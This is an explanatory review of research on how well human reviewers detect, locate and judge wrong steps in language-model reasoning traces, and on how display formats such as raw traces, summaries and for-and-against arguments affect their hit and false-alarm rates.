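# Human detection of wrong reasoning steps in model outputs, and the effect of display format

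## What a reviewer of model reasoning does, and how success is measured

A large language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When a question takes several steps, most current models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before or alongside the answer. A trace written as a single sequence of steps in ordinary language is a chain of thought. A step is the smallest part of the trace that a reader can judge by itself, such as one sum, one conversion, or one inference from a stated fact. Developers first elicited these traces because they made answers more accurate, and people now also read them when deciding whether to accept an answer.

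*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) notes that laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for effective human oversight of AI in high-risk settings, where "effective" means that it reliably reduces risk. One common form of oversight is sign-off, in which a person reviews an output and formally approves it. Whether sign-off reduces risk depends on how often the reviewer notices a wrong step and how often they object to a right one.

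### The trace, and what the reader sees of it

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, illustrate their displays with a question about a bathroom floor. The floor is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 six-inch tiles long. What is its area in square feet? A sound trace might run like this:

1. The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches.
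2. The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches.
3. 60 inches is 5 feet.
4. 120 inches is 10 feet.
5. The area is 5 × 10 = 50 square feet.

Suppose instead that the model writes in step 3 that 60 inches is 6 feet. Step 4 does not depend on step 3, so it stays correct. Step 5 becomes 6 × 10 = 60 square feet, and the multiplication is correct. Four of the five steps are therefore correct when checked separately, and the final answer looks plausible because 60 square feet is an ordinary size for a bathroom.

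Many commercial products hide the raw trace and show users a summary instead. For the faulty floor calculation, the summary might be "Converted the tile measurements to feet and multiplied the sides to get 60 square feet". This is a fair description of what the model wrote, but it leaves out the wrong step. A reader can still find out that 60 is wrong by working the problem, but the summary doesn't show where the model went wrong. A summary may also contain an error that the raw trace does not, and the reader then objects to a step the model never took.

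*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) distinguishes the trace, which is the sequence of tokens before the final answer, from the "reasoning representation", or display format, which is the form in which a user sees the trace. The paper does not treat the trace as a faithful record of the model's computation. Faithfulness is a separate problem.

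Participants in experiments usually read something closer to a tidy worked solution than to a raw trace. Zhou and colleagues used solutions of four to seven steps because they thought shorter ones might make the task trivial and longer ones might overburden readers. The traces in Lim and colleagues' study averaged just under four steps. Success rates from these experiments therefore measure how well people check a few lines when they read carefully.

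### Detecting, locating, explaining, correcting

"Checking the reasoning" covers several tasks, and a person can succeed at one while failing at another. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) separated four of them to test language models, and the division works equally well for people.

Detection means judging whether the trace contains an error at all. Localisation means naming the step where the error occurs, which by convention is the first wrong step, since the later errors follow from it. In the faulty floor example, that is step 3. A reviewer who points to step 5 is right that the floor does not measure 60 square feet, but would get no credit for localisation.

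Explaining an error means saying what is wrong with the step. In this example, a foot has twelve inches, so 60 inches cannot be 6 feet. Experimenters seldom ask reviewers to explain errors in their own words because such answers are hard to score. Li and colleagues had models pick an error type from a fixed list. Lim and colleagues gave human readers five options: incorrect calculation, incorrect premise, missing step, irrelevant reasoning, and other. Only the first two occurred in their material. The other three were decoys, which helped to distinguish people who understood the error from people who only had a general suspicion about the line containing it.

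To correct the error, the reviewer replaces the 6 with a 5 and carries the change through to get 50 square feet. Li and colleagues scored corrections only by the final answer.

Detecting, locating and correcting an error are not successive levels of skill. Someone who ignores the trace, calculates 5 × 10 and writes down 50 has detected the error and corrected the answer without locating the wrong step. An older model also corrected errors more often than it located or classified them. The 2023 version of GPT-4 that Li and colleagues tested corrected 88% of faulty solutions to grade-school word problems, found the first wrong step in 84%, and named the type of error in only 52%.

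Studies of human readers mostly measure detection and localisation. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants marked each solution as correct or incorrect, and those who chose "incorrect" then typed the number of the faulty step. Asking for the step reduces the effect of lucky guesses. A reviewer who rejects the faulty floor solution because they misremember 20 × 6 gets the same credit for detection as one who spots the conversion error, and only localisation distinguishes the two. On a five-step trace, a random choice of step is still right one time in five.

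Zhou and colleagues also say that checking a solution is a different cognitive task from solving the problem, and they compare their participants to code reviewers, with the model as the author of the code. They use this to justify giving grade-school problems to undergraduates, but the justification is only partial. On problems this easy, a participant can find the answer first and then read the trace only to see where it departs from their own working. A reviewer of a long medical or legal argument may not have an answer to compare against, and must then judge the steps on their merits.

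### Nine kinds of wrong step

Researchers need names for the types of error before they can say which ones reviewers miss. Li and colleagues derived nine types from faulty solutions found in earlier studies and in practice, and Zhou and colleagues used the same list in their study of human readers. Most of the types apply to the bathroom floor example.

| Error type | What goes wrong | On the tile floor |
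|---|---|---|
| Calculation | The expression is right, the result is wrong | 5 × 10 = 55 |
| Counting | The solution miscounts something | Nothing to count here; in an example from Li and colleagues, three trips to a shop become two |
| Context value | A number from the question changes | 12 × 6 = 72 inches for the width |
| Contradictory step | A result from an earlier step changes | Step 3 ends with 5 feet, step 5 starts from 8 |
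| Missing step | A necessary step is absent | The width stays in inches: 60 × 10 = 600 |
| Hallucination | The solution adds a fact that is not in the question | "The bath covers 15 square feet, so 50 − 15 = 35" |
| Unit conversion | The relation between two units is wrong | 60 inches = 6 feet |
| Operator | One wrong operation, correctly carried out | 5 + 10 = 15 |
| Formula confusion | The formula belongs to some other quantity | 5 + 10 + 5 + 10 = 30, which is the perimeter |

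Some of these errors are harder to spot than they seem. Li and colleagues illustrate formula confusion with a problem about painting a bedroom, in which the solver must subtract the areas of the doors and the window from the area of the walls. One doorway is 3 feet by 7, so its area is 21 square feet, but the faulty solution adds up the four sides and gets 20. The final answer is therefore 561 square feet instead of 560, and a reviewer can't catch an error that small by judging whether the answer is plausible.

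The types of error also differ in where a reviewer has to look. A reviewer can find a calculation error by checking the arithmetic in a single line. A line with a wrong context value can have correct arithmetic, so the reviewer has to check it against the question. A contradictory step has to be checked against earlier lines, and a missing step leaves no line to inspect. A display that keeps the question in view would probably help reviewers find wrong context values but do little for missing steps, though this is a guess that experiments would need to test.

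Missing steps also complicate localisation. In the worked example from Li and colleagues, a solution adds 2 hours, 24 minutes and another 24 minutes and gets 50. The line with the addition is labelled as the error. If a reader instead placed the error before that line, where the hours should have been converted to minutes, the answer would be right in substance but hard to score.

It is not always clear which label a wrong step should get. "60 inches = 6 feet" is a unit conversion error if the model assumed a foot has ten inches. If the model had written "60 ÷ 12 = 6", the same wrong number would be a calculation error. The line "60 inches = 6 feet" alone doesn't show which mistake the model made. Other papers also use different categories. *Learning to Check* (2024) has only three: calculation errors, errors in the expression to calculate, and goal errors, where the model works out a quantity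 that is already given, cannot be derived from the known conditions, or is irrelevant to the answer. Most of the nine types would count as wrong expressions. *Can LLMs understand Math?* (2025) has seven labels, which came from clustering models' own reflections on their wrong answers. Some of these, such as junk text or a missing final answer, describe a whole output and can't be applied to a single step. A result about "calculation errors" therefore applies only to the scheme used to obtain it, and all three schemes come from mathematics.

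### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and the willingness to flag

A reviewer reads a set of traces, some faulty and some sound, and flags the ones that seem faulty. The hit rate H is the share of faulty traces flagged, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound traces flagged. A faulty trace that goes unflagged is a miss. Automation researchers call this over-trust, because the reviewer has accepted a wrong output.

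The hit rate alone means very little. All 1,800 solutions in Li and colleagues' test set are faulty, so the set can measure only the hit rate. Mistral-7B, one of the small models they tested, called 8% of the faulty grade-school solutions wrong when the prompt asked whether the solution was correct. When the prompt asked for a correction, it called 100% of them wrong but corrected none, so its perfect hit rate does not show that it could reliably detect errors.

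Signal detection theory measures how well a reviewer tells wrong steps from correct ones separately from how readily the reviewer objects. Psychologists first used it to study perception, such as how well a listener tells a faint tone from silence. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists later uses, including medical diagnosis, jury decisions and industrial inspection, where the "signal" is an unacceptable item. Reviewing traces is close to industrial inspection, and Langer and colleagues apply the theory to people who watch for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. They point out that someone must choose a standard of what counts as unfair before unfairness can be judged, whereas in the tile floor example the standard is arithmetic.

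The theory works as follows. Each trace leaves the reviewer with some impression of wrongness, weak or strong. The impression varies. A sound trace may look odd because of clumsy wording, and a faulty one may look fine because the reader's attention wandered. On average, though, faulty traces give the stronger impression, provided that the reviewer can tell the two apart at all. The reviewer sets a threshold, the criterion, and flags every trace whose impression exceeds it. Two quantities then determine H and F: how far apart the average impressions of faulty and sound traces lie, and where the criterion sits. The formulas recover them from the two rates:

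d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. The sensitivity d' (pronounced "d prime") is the distance between the two averages in these units. A reviewer with a d' of 0 cannot tell faulty traces from sound ones, and a larger d' means better discrimination. The criterion measure c is the distance of the threshold from the neutral point midway between the averages. Because the signal here is a faulty trace, a positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to flag traces, and a negative c means the reviewer flags them readily. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors leave out the minus sign in front of the formula for c, so readers comparing studies should check the sign.

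Suppose a reviewer has H = 85% and F = 8%. Then z(H) is 1.036 and z(F) is −1.405, so d' is 2.44 and c is 0.18, a slight reluctance to flag. A second reviewer has the same d' but flags only when nearly certain, with c = 1, which gives H = 58.7% and F = 1.32%. The two are equally able to tell faulty traces from sound ones, but which of them has the higher percentage of correct judgments, the figure that studies most often report, depends on how many traces are faulty. If 1% are faulty, the first reviewer is right about 92% of the traces and the second about 98%. If 90% are faulty, the first is right about 86% and the second about 63%.

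When readers of one display format catch more errors than readers of another, the format may have made errors easier to see, or it may have made people more inclined to object. Stanislaw and Todorov note that factory quality inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because their criterion changes. This finding has led to remedies that would fail if the inspectors were losing sensitivity instead.

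The measure d' is independent of the criterion only if the impressions of faulty and sound traces both follow normal curves with equal spread. Stanislaw and Todorov note that these assumptions can be tested with graded confidence ratings but not with yes/no judgments. Equal spread is doubtful for reasoning traces, because a set of faulty traces that mixes glaring errors with nearly invisible ones would probably give more varied impressions than a set of sound ones. Also, z is infinite at 0% and 100%, so if a reader flags all nine faulty items, for example, d' cannot be computed without a correction. The most common correction replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of items of that kind.

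### Why the error share matters

H and F describe the reviewer. What a flag or an approval is worth depends also on the error share, the proportion of reviewed traces that contain an error. If p is the error share, then

share of flags that are right = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

The first hypothetical reviewer, with H = 85% and F = 8%, gets very different results from two piles of 1,000 traces.

| | 10 faulty in 1,000 | 900 faulty in 1,000 |
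|---|---|---|
| Faulty traces flagged | 8.5 | 765 |
| Sound traces flagged | 79.2 | 8 |
| Share of flags that are right | 9.7% | 99.0% |
| Faulty traces approved | 1.5 | 135 |
| Sound traces approved | 910.8 | 92 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 0.16% | 59% |

In the first pile, more than nine flags in ten are mistaken. The reviewer is still useful, because wrong answers fall from 1% of the pile to 0.16% of what the reviewer approves. But whoever follows up the flags will spend most of their time on sound traces and may well stop taking the flags seriously. F would have to fall from 8% to below 0.9%, with H unchanged, for even half the flags to be right. In the second pile, the flags are almost always right, but most of what the reviewer approves is wrong, even though the hit rate is still 85%.

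The calculation assumes that H and F stay constant when the error share changes, but they probably do not, because people miss targets more often when targets are rare.

Laboratory studies tend to resemble the second pile. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, each participant saw ten solutions, one for each of the nine error types and one with no errors. The researchers acknowledge this imbalance as a limitation and explain that a balanced set would have needed 18 questions, which they thought too tiring. A participant who marked all ten as incorrect would score 90% for detection. The design also rules out a useful d' for a single participant, because with one sound solution F is either 0% or 100%. The common correction turns these into 0.5/1 and (1 − 0.5)/1, which are both 50%, so it would erase the difference between a reader who raised a false alarm and one who did not. Pooling the participants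 in each format helps a little, but 125 people in four formats give only about thirty judgments of sound solutions per format. That is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate of a few per cent precisely, let alone one below 0.9%.

### Seeded and naturally occurring errors

To compute any of these figures, the experimenter must know which traces contain errors and where. The usual method is to use seeded errors, which someone places in a trace on purpose so that their locations are known from the start. Naturally occurring errors are those a model makes on its own, and someone has to find them before an experiment can use them.

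Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to insert their errors. They gave it a correct solution and a rule for one type of error, and told it to alter a single step by that rule and carry the wrong value through the later steps that depend on it. The final answer had to change. Human evaluators checked 180 of the 1,800 results and found that 92.5% met all the requirements. In the remaining items, about one in thirteen, a reader may be marked wrong because the label is at fault. The hand-made examples that the researchers gave GPT-4 to imitate also contain some leftovers from the original solutions. In the hallucination example, an invented traffic jam adds 20 minutes to a journey and the sum correctly comes to 188, but the sentence around it still gives the old total of 168. A reader could catch that mismatch without noticing the traffic jam.

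Lim and colleagues used more recent text. They had GPT-5 write traces in six formats and kept only the 27 of 140 candidate problems that it answered correctly in all six. They then introduced errors into the traces for nine of these problems, producing 42 faulty traces, and checked by hand that each had exactly one intended error. They seeded errors because natural ones are hard to control across formats. A model that writes a separate solution for each format may make an error in one but not another, or make errors at different places in both, so a difference in hit rates could not be attributed to the display.

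Seeded errors let experimenters control which fault appears and where. If the same fault sits at the same step in plain text and in a diagram, and readers find it more often in the diagram, the display is a reasonable explanation. But seeded errors cannot establish how often reviewers catch the mistakes that models really make, because the experimenter chooses the mix of errors. An average over nine types in equal numbers measures how well readers do on that mix, which may not match what any model produces. The choice of problems matters too. Lim and colleagues placed their errors in problems that the model had solved six times, but real errors are probably more common in harder problems, where the reviewer is also less sure of the material.

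Seeded errors may also be easier to notice than a model's own, because the surrounding text is sound. Under the rules of Li and colleagues, a solution with a wrong context value uses the wrong number once and the correct number everywhere else. A model that has really misread a question might well misread it the same way throughout, for example by assuming twelve tiles from the first line to the last, and then the trace contains no inconsistency for the reader to notice.

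Naturally occurring errors avoid these objections but have other problems. Someone has to decide which step is the first wrong one, and outside arithmetic competent people may disagree. A trace may contain several errors, some of which do not affect the answer. If the model is good and the problems are easy, the experimenter must read many traces to collect a few dozen faulty ones. A hit rate on natural errors is evidence about practice for the model, problems and readers tested, but it may need measuring again when the next model makes different mistakes. An experimenter could in principle combine the two approaches by rewriting one naturally faulty trace as plain text, code and a graph. Someone would need to check the rewritten versions by hand, since a model that turns "60 inches = 6 feet" into a line of code may correct the error by dividing by 12.

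## Reading reasoning as plain text

Plain text is the simplest display format. The reasoning appears as a few paragraphs or a numbered list, with no highlighting or clickable elements. This gives the reviewer individual steps to check. In the bathroom floor example, someone who sees only "60 square feet" must work the whole problem to test it, while someone who sees "60 inches is 6 feet" needs only to remember how many inches make a foot. The text also makes the answer more believable. Five orderly lines that end in 60 look like competent work, and a hurried reader may accept the result for that reason.

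Signal detection theory can separate these effects. If readers use the text to check the answer, they should accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which raises d'. If the text only makes answers more believable, readers should accept more of both, which raises c and leaves d' unchanged. Most of the experiments below asked people to judge a final answer, not to name a faulty step, so they measure detection and provide little evidence about localisation.

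### Explanations raise acceptance of right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictitious model called Theta answered every question, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation. The researchers generated these explanations by telling ChatGPT which answer to defend, so the explanations for wrong answers were as fluent as those for right ones. Half of the answers also included links to sources.

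When there were no links, an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. If rejecting a wrong answer counts as a hit and rejecting a right one as a false alarm, the hit rate fell from 21.8% to 17.2% and the false-alarm rate from 32.8% to 21.8%. Calculated from these rates, the criterion c rose from 0.61 to 0.86, so readers became more reluctant to object. Their sensitivity (d') was −0.33 without an explanation and −0.17 with one, so they did worse than chance in both conditions. This is because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, and the wrong answer was therefore often the one that came naturally.

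Participants' ratings are perhaps more worrying than the hit rate. On a seven-point scale, they rated the justification of right answers at 5.52 and of wrong answers at 5.51. An explanation for a wrong answer also raised their confidence from 4.92 to 5.47 and cut the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65.3% to 27.6%.

Length has a similar effect. UC Irvine (2025) describes experiments in which Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people how likely a model's answers to exam questions were to be correct. Participants overestimated the model's accuracy and were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that people tend to trust fluent, well-structured text whether or not it is true, and rarely verify it systematically.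 In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, a study of suggested news headlines, explanations also raised self-reported trust when readers could compare several responses.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links to sources had a different effect from explanations. When an answer had no explanation, adding links raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. A link leads to evidence that the model did not write, and the links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one.

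### Errors that are visible in the text

A fluent argument for a wrong answer may contain nothing that a lay reader could catch. Cases where a sign of the problem is visible in the text itself are more informative.

Three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One began with the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. The explanations had fewer than 180 words and required no special knowledge, and the researchers expected most people to notice the contradictions. Readers accepted the wrong answer in 69.7% of cases when the explanation contradicted itself and in 83.3% when it did not. This comparison is less controlled than the rest of the experiment, because the contradictions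 arose by accident in three questions that may have differed from the others in other ways.

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people six short factual questions, each with a model's answer and a step-by-step rationale. Three of the rationales were sound, and three contained deliberately planted flaws. The rationale appeared with the answer for some participants, after a short delay for others, and only when they pressed a button for the rest. The researchers also varied a closing sentence, which expressed either certainty or uncertainty about the reasoning, or was left out.

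Participants accepted the answer in 94% of cases with a sound rationale and in 86% with a flawed one. The 86% may not indicate over-trust, because a flawed rationale can still lead to a correct answer. In the paper's example, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the answer given is correctly no. The flawed rationale places Miami in California but then notes that the city lies on the Atlantic. Participants who accepted this answer may have noticed the error and ignored it, or they may have missed it, and the acceptance rate cannot distinguish the two. The researchers also asked whether the rationale seemed correct, which would have settled the matter, but they report no figures for that question. Sign-off is ambiguous in the same way when an approval form covers only the result.

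The timing of the rationale made no significant difference to acceptance, which was 89% when the rationale appeared at once, 95% after a delay and 88% on request. But each group had only 22 or 23 people, so this does not show that timing has no effect. The seven-point gap between the delayed and on-request groups is almost as large as the eight-point gap between sound and flawed rationales, which was significant. The effect of a flaw was easier to detect because every participant saw both kinds of rationale.

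The closing sentence had a larger effect than the flaw. Acceptance was 96% when the sentence expressed certainty, 91% when there was no such sentence and 84% when it expressed doubt, although it added no evidence about the question. In their comments, participants described themselves as auditors who went through the steps to see where bad information came from. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that people use rationales to decide how far to trust an answer. They may be right, but one sentence about confidence can still sway a reader who intends to audit.

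### Exam answers that readers could not verify

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose problems that their readers mostly could not solve. They argue that people who can work out the answer themselves do not need the explanation, and that an experiment with such people cannot show the explanation's effect. The mathematics, physics and chemistry problems came from JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The readers were high-school graduates, who could be expected to know the vocabulary but seldom the method.

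Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong. Half of the problems were the same for everyone, and the rest were drawn at random from a larger pool. Participants first said whether they knew the answer, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. Then they saw the model's answer and judged whether it was correct. They were paid three dollars plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

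The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw the raw trace from DeepSeek R1, the model that produced the answers. The third saw a short summary of that trace. The fourth read a one-sided explanation, which a different model wrote afterwards to argue for the answer. The fifth read reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong.

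One of the problems these readers saw was the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2, which equals π²/4 − 2. The trace uses a symmetry rule to remove the exponential and then integrates by parts twice. It also contains remarks such as "But wait", each followed by a recheck of a condition. A school leaver can confirm that x² cos x has the same value at x and −x. It is harder to judge whether the symmetry rule itself holds, and the answer depends on it.

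In the table below, the first two columns of figures and the last follow directly from the paper's rates, and d' and c are calculated from those rates. A hit here means rejecting a wrong answer.

| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | d' | c | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 45.8% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 47.3% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 46.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 | 41.9% |
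| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 49.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 42.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% | 0.54 | 0.19 | 40.9% |

Performance was poor throughout. For comparison, the hypothetical reviewer in the previous section had a d' of 2.44. If a person had accepted every answer in this experiment, 50% of the accepted answers would have been wrong. Reading the trace lowered that share only to 41.9%.

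The paper also reports precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) and recall (the share of right answers that readers accepted). Since half of the answers were wrong, these figures imply that readers rejected 46.7% of wrong answers with the answer only, 44.8% with the trace, 47.9% with the summary, 41.7% with the one-sided explanation and 53.1% with both sides. These rates differ slightly from the table, seemingly because the precision and recall figures leave out one participant in every condition but the last. They give a d' of about 0.19 for the answer only, 0.58 for the trace and 0.54 for both sides, and a c of about 0.18, 0.42 and 0.19. Trace readers rejected slightly fewer wrong answers than answer-only readers by these figures, but the two groups are equal in the table. The difference is too small to interpret because it depends on whether one participant per condition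 is included.

### Were the traces informative?

The figures only partly support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces and after-the-fact explanations are "persuasive but not informative". Trace readers accepted 64.5% of all answers, against 57.3% for people who saw only the answer, so the traces were persuasive. But acceptance rose by nearly 15 points for right answers and did not rise for wrong ones, whereas persuasion alone should have raised both. Trace readers' d' was also as high as that of people who read both sides, the only group the paper credits with a genuine improvement. The conclusion fits the one-sided explanation somewhat better, since that explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%, though it raised acceptance of right answers more.

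Reading the trace is of limited help to someone who signs off outputs. Trace readers rejected 25% of right answers, compared with about 40% for answer-only readers. But they were no better at catching wrong answers, and still accepted more than half of them.

Several statements in the paper conflict with its tables. The introduction says that traces and after-the-fact explanations significantly increased false trust over the baseline. The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and the answer-only baseline has the highest rate, 47.3%. A footnote acknowledges this and suggests that people with little subject knowledge cannot tell right from wrong when they see only an answer. That is plausible, but it would mean that the explanations helped. The paper also says that only readers of the for-and-against text accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong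 ones than the baseline group, but readers of the summary did both too, by smaller margins.

The significance tests do not support the claim about the baseline either, because the regressions compare each condition with the for-and-against condition and never compare the trace with the answer only. Compared with for-and-against readers, people who saw only the answer had 0.72 times the odds of a correct judgment (p = 0.032), and people who read one-sided explanations had 1.73 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer (p = 0.017). Trace readers did not differ significantly from for-and-against readers on either measure. Even the two significant results look fragile. The raw difference in accuracy between for-and-against and answer-only readers is 7.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0, and the interval for the standardised size of the one-sided effect also includes zero.

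The overall results may understate how much the traces helped, because fewer people in the trace group said they already knew the answer. Working back from the paper's rounded percentages, people said they knew it in about 35 of 192 cases in the answer-only group, but in only about 11 of 200 in the trace group. They said this before they saw any explanation, so the groups must have differed from the start. Without these cases, accuracy was about 47% with the answer only and 60% with the trace, a gap of roughly two and a half standard errors if every judgment counts as independent. The judgments are not independent, since each person made eight, and nobody planned this comparison in advance. Still, it is some evidence against the conclusion that traces carried no information for readers who could not solve the problem.

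The traces did harm in the cases that readers found easy to follow. After each judgment, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 56.5% of the raw traces, the lowest share of any format, and for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, the highest. By counts worked back from the paper's percentages, readers who found a trace helpful rejected only 8 of 51 wrong answers, while readers who found it unhelpful rejected 38 of 49. The second group also rejected about half of the right answers, so much of the difference reflects a general willingness to reject answers. Cause and effect are also uncertain, because participants rated helpfulness after giving their verdict, and someone who has just rejected an answer has little reason to praise the reasoning behind it. Still, a reviewer's report that the reasoning was clear and helpful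 is not evidence that they checked it.

### Arguments for and against

The text with arguments on both sides had the lowest share of wrong answers among those accepted and the highest hit rate, 53.1%. The example in the paper casts doubt on the general explanation that the opposing arguments exposed errors. The answer to the integral problem was right, and the case against it describes only mistakes that somebody could have made, not mistakes found in the solution. The symmetry rule might be misapplied, or a sign might be wrong in the integration by parts, which would lead to option B. A case against a wrong answer might have identified the real fault, but the prompt asked for reasons on both sides for every answer, so readers could not treat the presence of objections as a sign of error.

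The opposing arguments may just have made people more willing to object. If trace readers had kept their d' of 0.57 but objected as readily as the for-and-against readers (c = 0.19), they would have rejected about 54% of the wrong answers and 32% of the right ones, close to the 53% and 32% that the for-and-against readers rejected. The two groups could therefore tell right from wrong about equally well but set different thresholds for objecting. An organisation might get the same shift more easily by telling its reviewers that it prefers false alarms to misses, though Palod and colleagues did not test this.

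Arguments on both sides can also make judgments worse. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible people found the answers to common-sense questions, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the designated answer is the bedroom. GPT-4o wrote a case for and a case against each answer. Readers saw the case for, the case against, or both, and the researchers compared their ratings with those from other people who saw no arguments.

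Readers rated a wrong answer almost half a point higher when shown an argument for it, but an argument for a right answer lowered its rating, by 0.26 points on one set of questions and 0.44 on the other. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues at length that an obvious thing is plausible, readers infer that it is only plausible. When readers saw both arguments, the ratings of right answers fell by 0.75 and 0.65 points, while those of wrong answers hardly changed. Calculated from the paper's averages, the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers shrank from about 1.8 points to 1.0 on one set and from about 1.9 to 1.5 on the other.

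This is the reverse of the result for the exam problems, probably because of what the readers knew beforehand. Nearly everyone already has a sound opinion about bedrooms and radios, so reading a page of arguments could only make their judgments worse, whereas the exam readers had little prior knowledge of their problems. The exam data offer weak support for this explanation. Readers who said they already knew the answer judged 80.0% of items correctly when they saw only the answer, and 61.5% when they read both sides. However, the second figure seems to be based on only 13 judgments, and testing the explanation would require an experiment that gives the same arguments to people with different amounts of knowledge.

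### Reasoning shown without the answer

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view of written reasoning in *LLM4Trust*, a small study. They asked 20 volunteers to use a diagram of who trusts whom in an online network to infer how far one member trusts another. Each of the 12 questions appeared twice, once alone and once with a model's step-by-step reasoning. The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning makes a model's judgments easier to explain and encourages users to accept them.

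The researchers had removed the model's final answer from the text so that people would read it carefully. Readers had to follow the steps to reach a conclusion instead of just accepting or rejecting the model's. Any benefit may therefore come partly from having to answer before seeing the model's verdict. The experiment offers little evidence about catching errors, though. The concepts were new to the participants, so following a mostly sound explanation could improve their accuracy whether or not they could spot a faulty one. Wang and colleagues compared averages over all explanations, which cannot show whether readers also accepted the faulty ones, which would be over-trust.

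### What subject knowledge adds

Palod and colleagues' breakdown by familiarity is the most direct evidence in these experiments of what a reader's own knowledge contributes. Its figures are the share of all answers, right and wrong, that people judged correctly.

| What readers saw | "I know the answer" | "I might solve it" | "I cannot solve it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
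| Raw trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who knew the answer did well without any reasoning text, because they had given their own answer before seeing the model's and could compare the two. Readers in the other two columns were close to chance when they saw only the answer, and no display took them above 64%. The large differences between displays in the first column are weak evidence, since every entry except the answer-only one seems to rest on just 11 to 24 judgments. The paper's advice that knowledgeable readers do especially well with summaries therefore has very little support.

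Participants in this experiment reported their own knowledge. Those who claimed to know still misjudged one answer in five in the best condition, and some may have been confidently wrong about the problem itself. People in the middle column had enough background to feel that they could follow. When shown a summary, they judged 51.8% of answers correctly, and 44.9% of the answers they accepted were wrong.

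Reviewers of professional work often know the field but not the particular problem. Scores on grade-school arithmetic shown as plain text are weak evidence of how well these reviewers find errors. The closest evidence comes from mathematicians who grade model-written proofs.

### How far expert graders agree

Grading a proof is similar to reviewing a long trace, because the grader must decide whether each inference follows and can't just look up a single number. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of models on research-level mathematics, several people independently graded answers to 43 of the questions, which yielded 144 pairs of judgments. Graders gave the same overall mark, on a scale from 0 to 3, in 56.2% of the pairs, and marks within one point of each other in 89.6%.

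Graders agreed in 93.7% of pairs on whether the end result was correct, but in only 66.7% on whether the solution contained incorrect logic, which is the judgment a reviewer of reasoning has to make. If every solution has a true label and graders err independently and at the same rate, 66.7% agreement implies that each grader is right about 79% of the time, and 93.7% agreement implies about 97%. Real graders probably make some of the same mistakes, which would make them less accurate than these estimates. Some agreement also occurs by chance, since two graders who each flagged a random fifth of the solutions for incorrect logic would still agree 68% of the time. We can't tell how much of the 66.7% reflects skill without knowing how often graders used the label.

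When the researchers examined the disagreements, they found that the second grader sometimes marked a sound solution as wrong because they did not know that a theorem cited by the model exists and applies to the problem. These false alarms came from people with advanced training who lacked one fact from a neighbouring specialty. The researchers expect fewer such errors from the main graders, who know the area of their own questions better. The same gap in knowledge could just as well produce misses, since a reader who does not know the literature cannot tell a genuine theorem from an invented one and may accept a confident citation.

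Individual graders rarely report being unsure. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of model-written proofs, human judges labelled each proof correct or incorrect and gave a written reason. They could also mark a verdict as uncertain, which was useful for nearly correct proofs with subtle errors, but they did so for fewer than 3% of proofs. The two projects used different problems and graders, so their figures are not directly comparable, but together they suggest that a grader's certainty is a poor guide to whether a second expert would agree.

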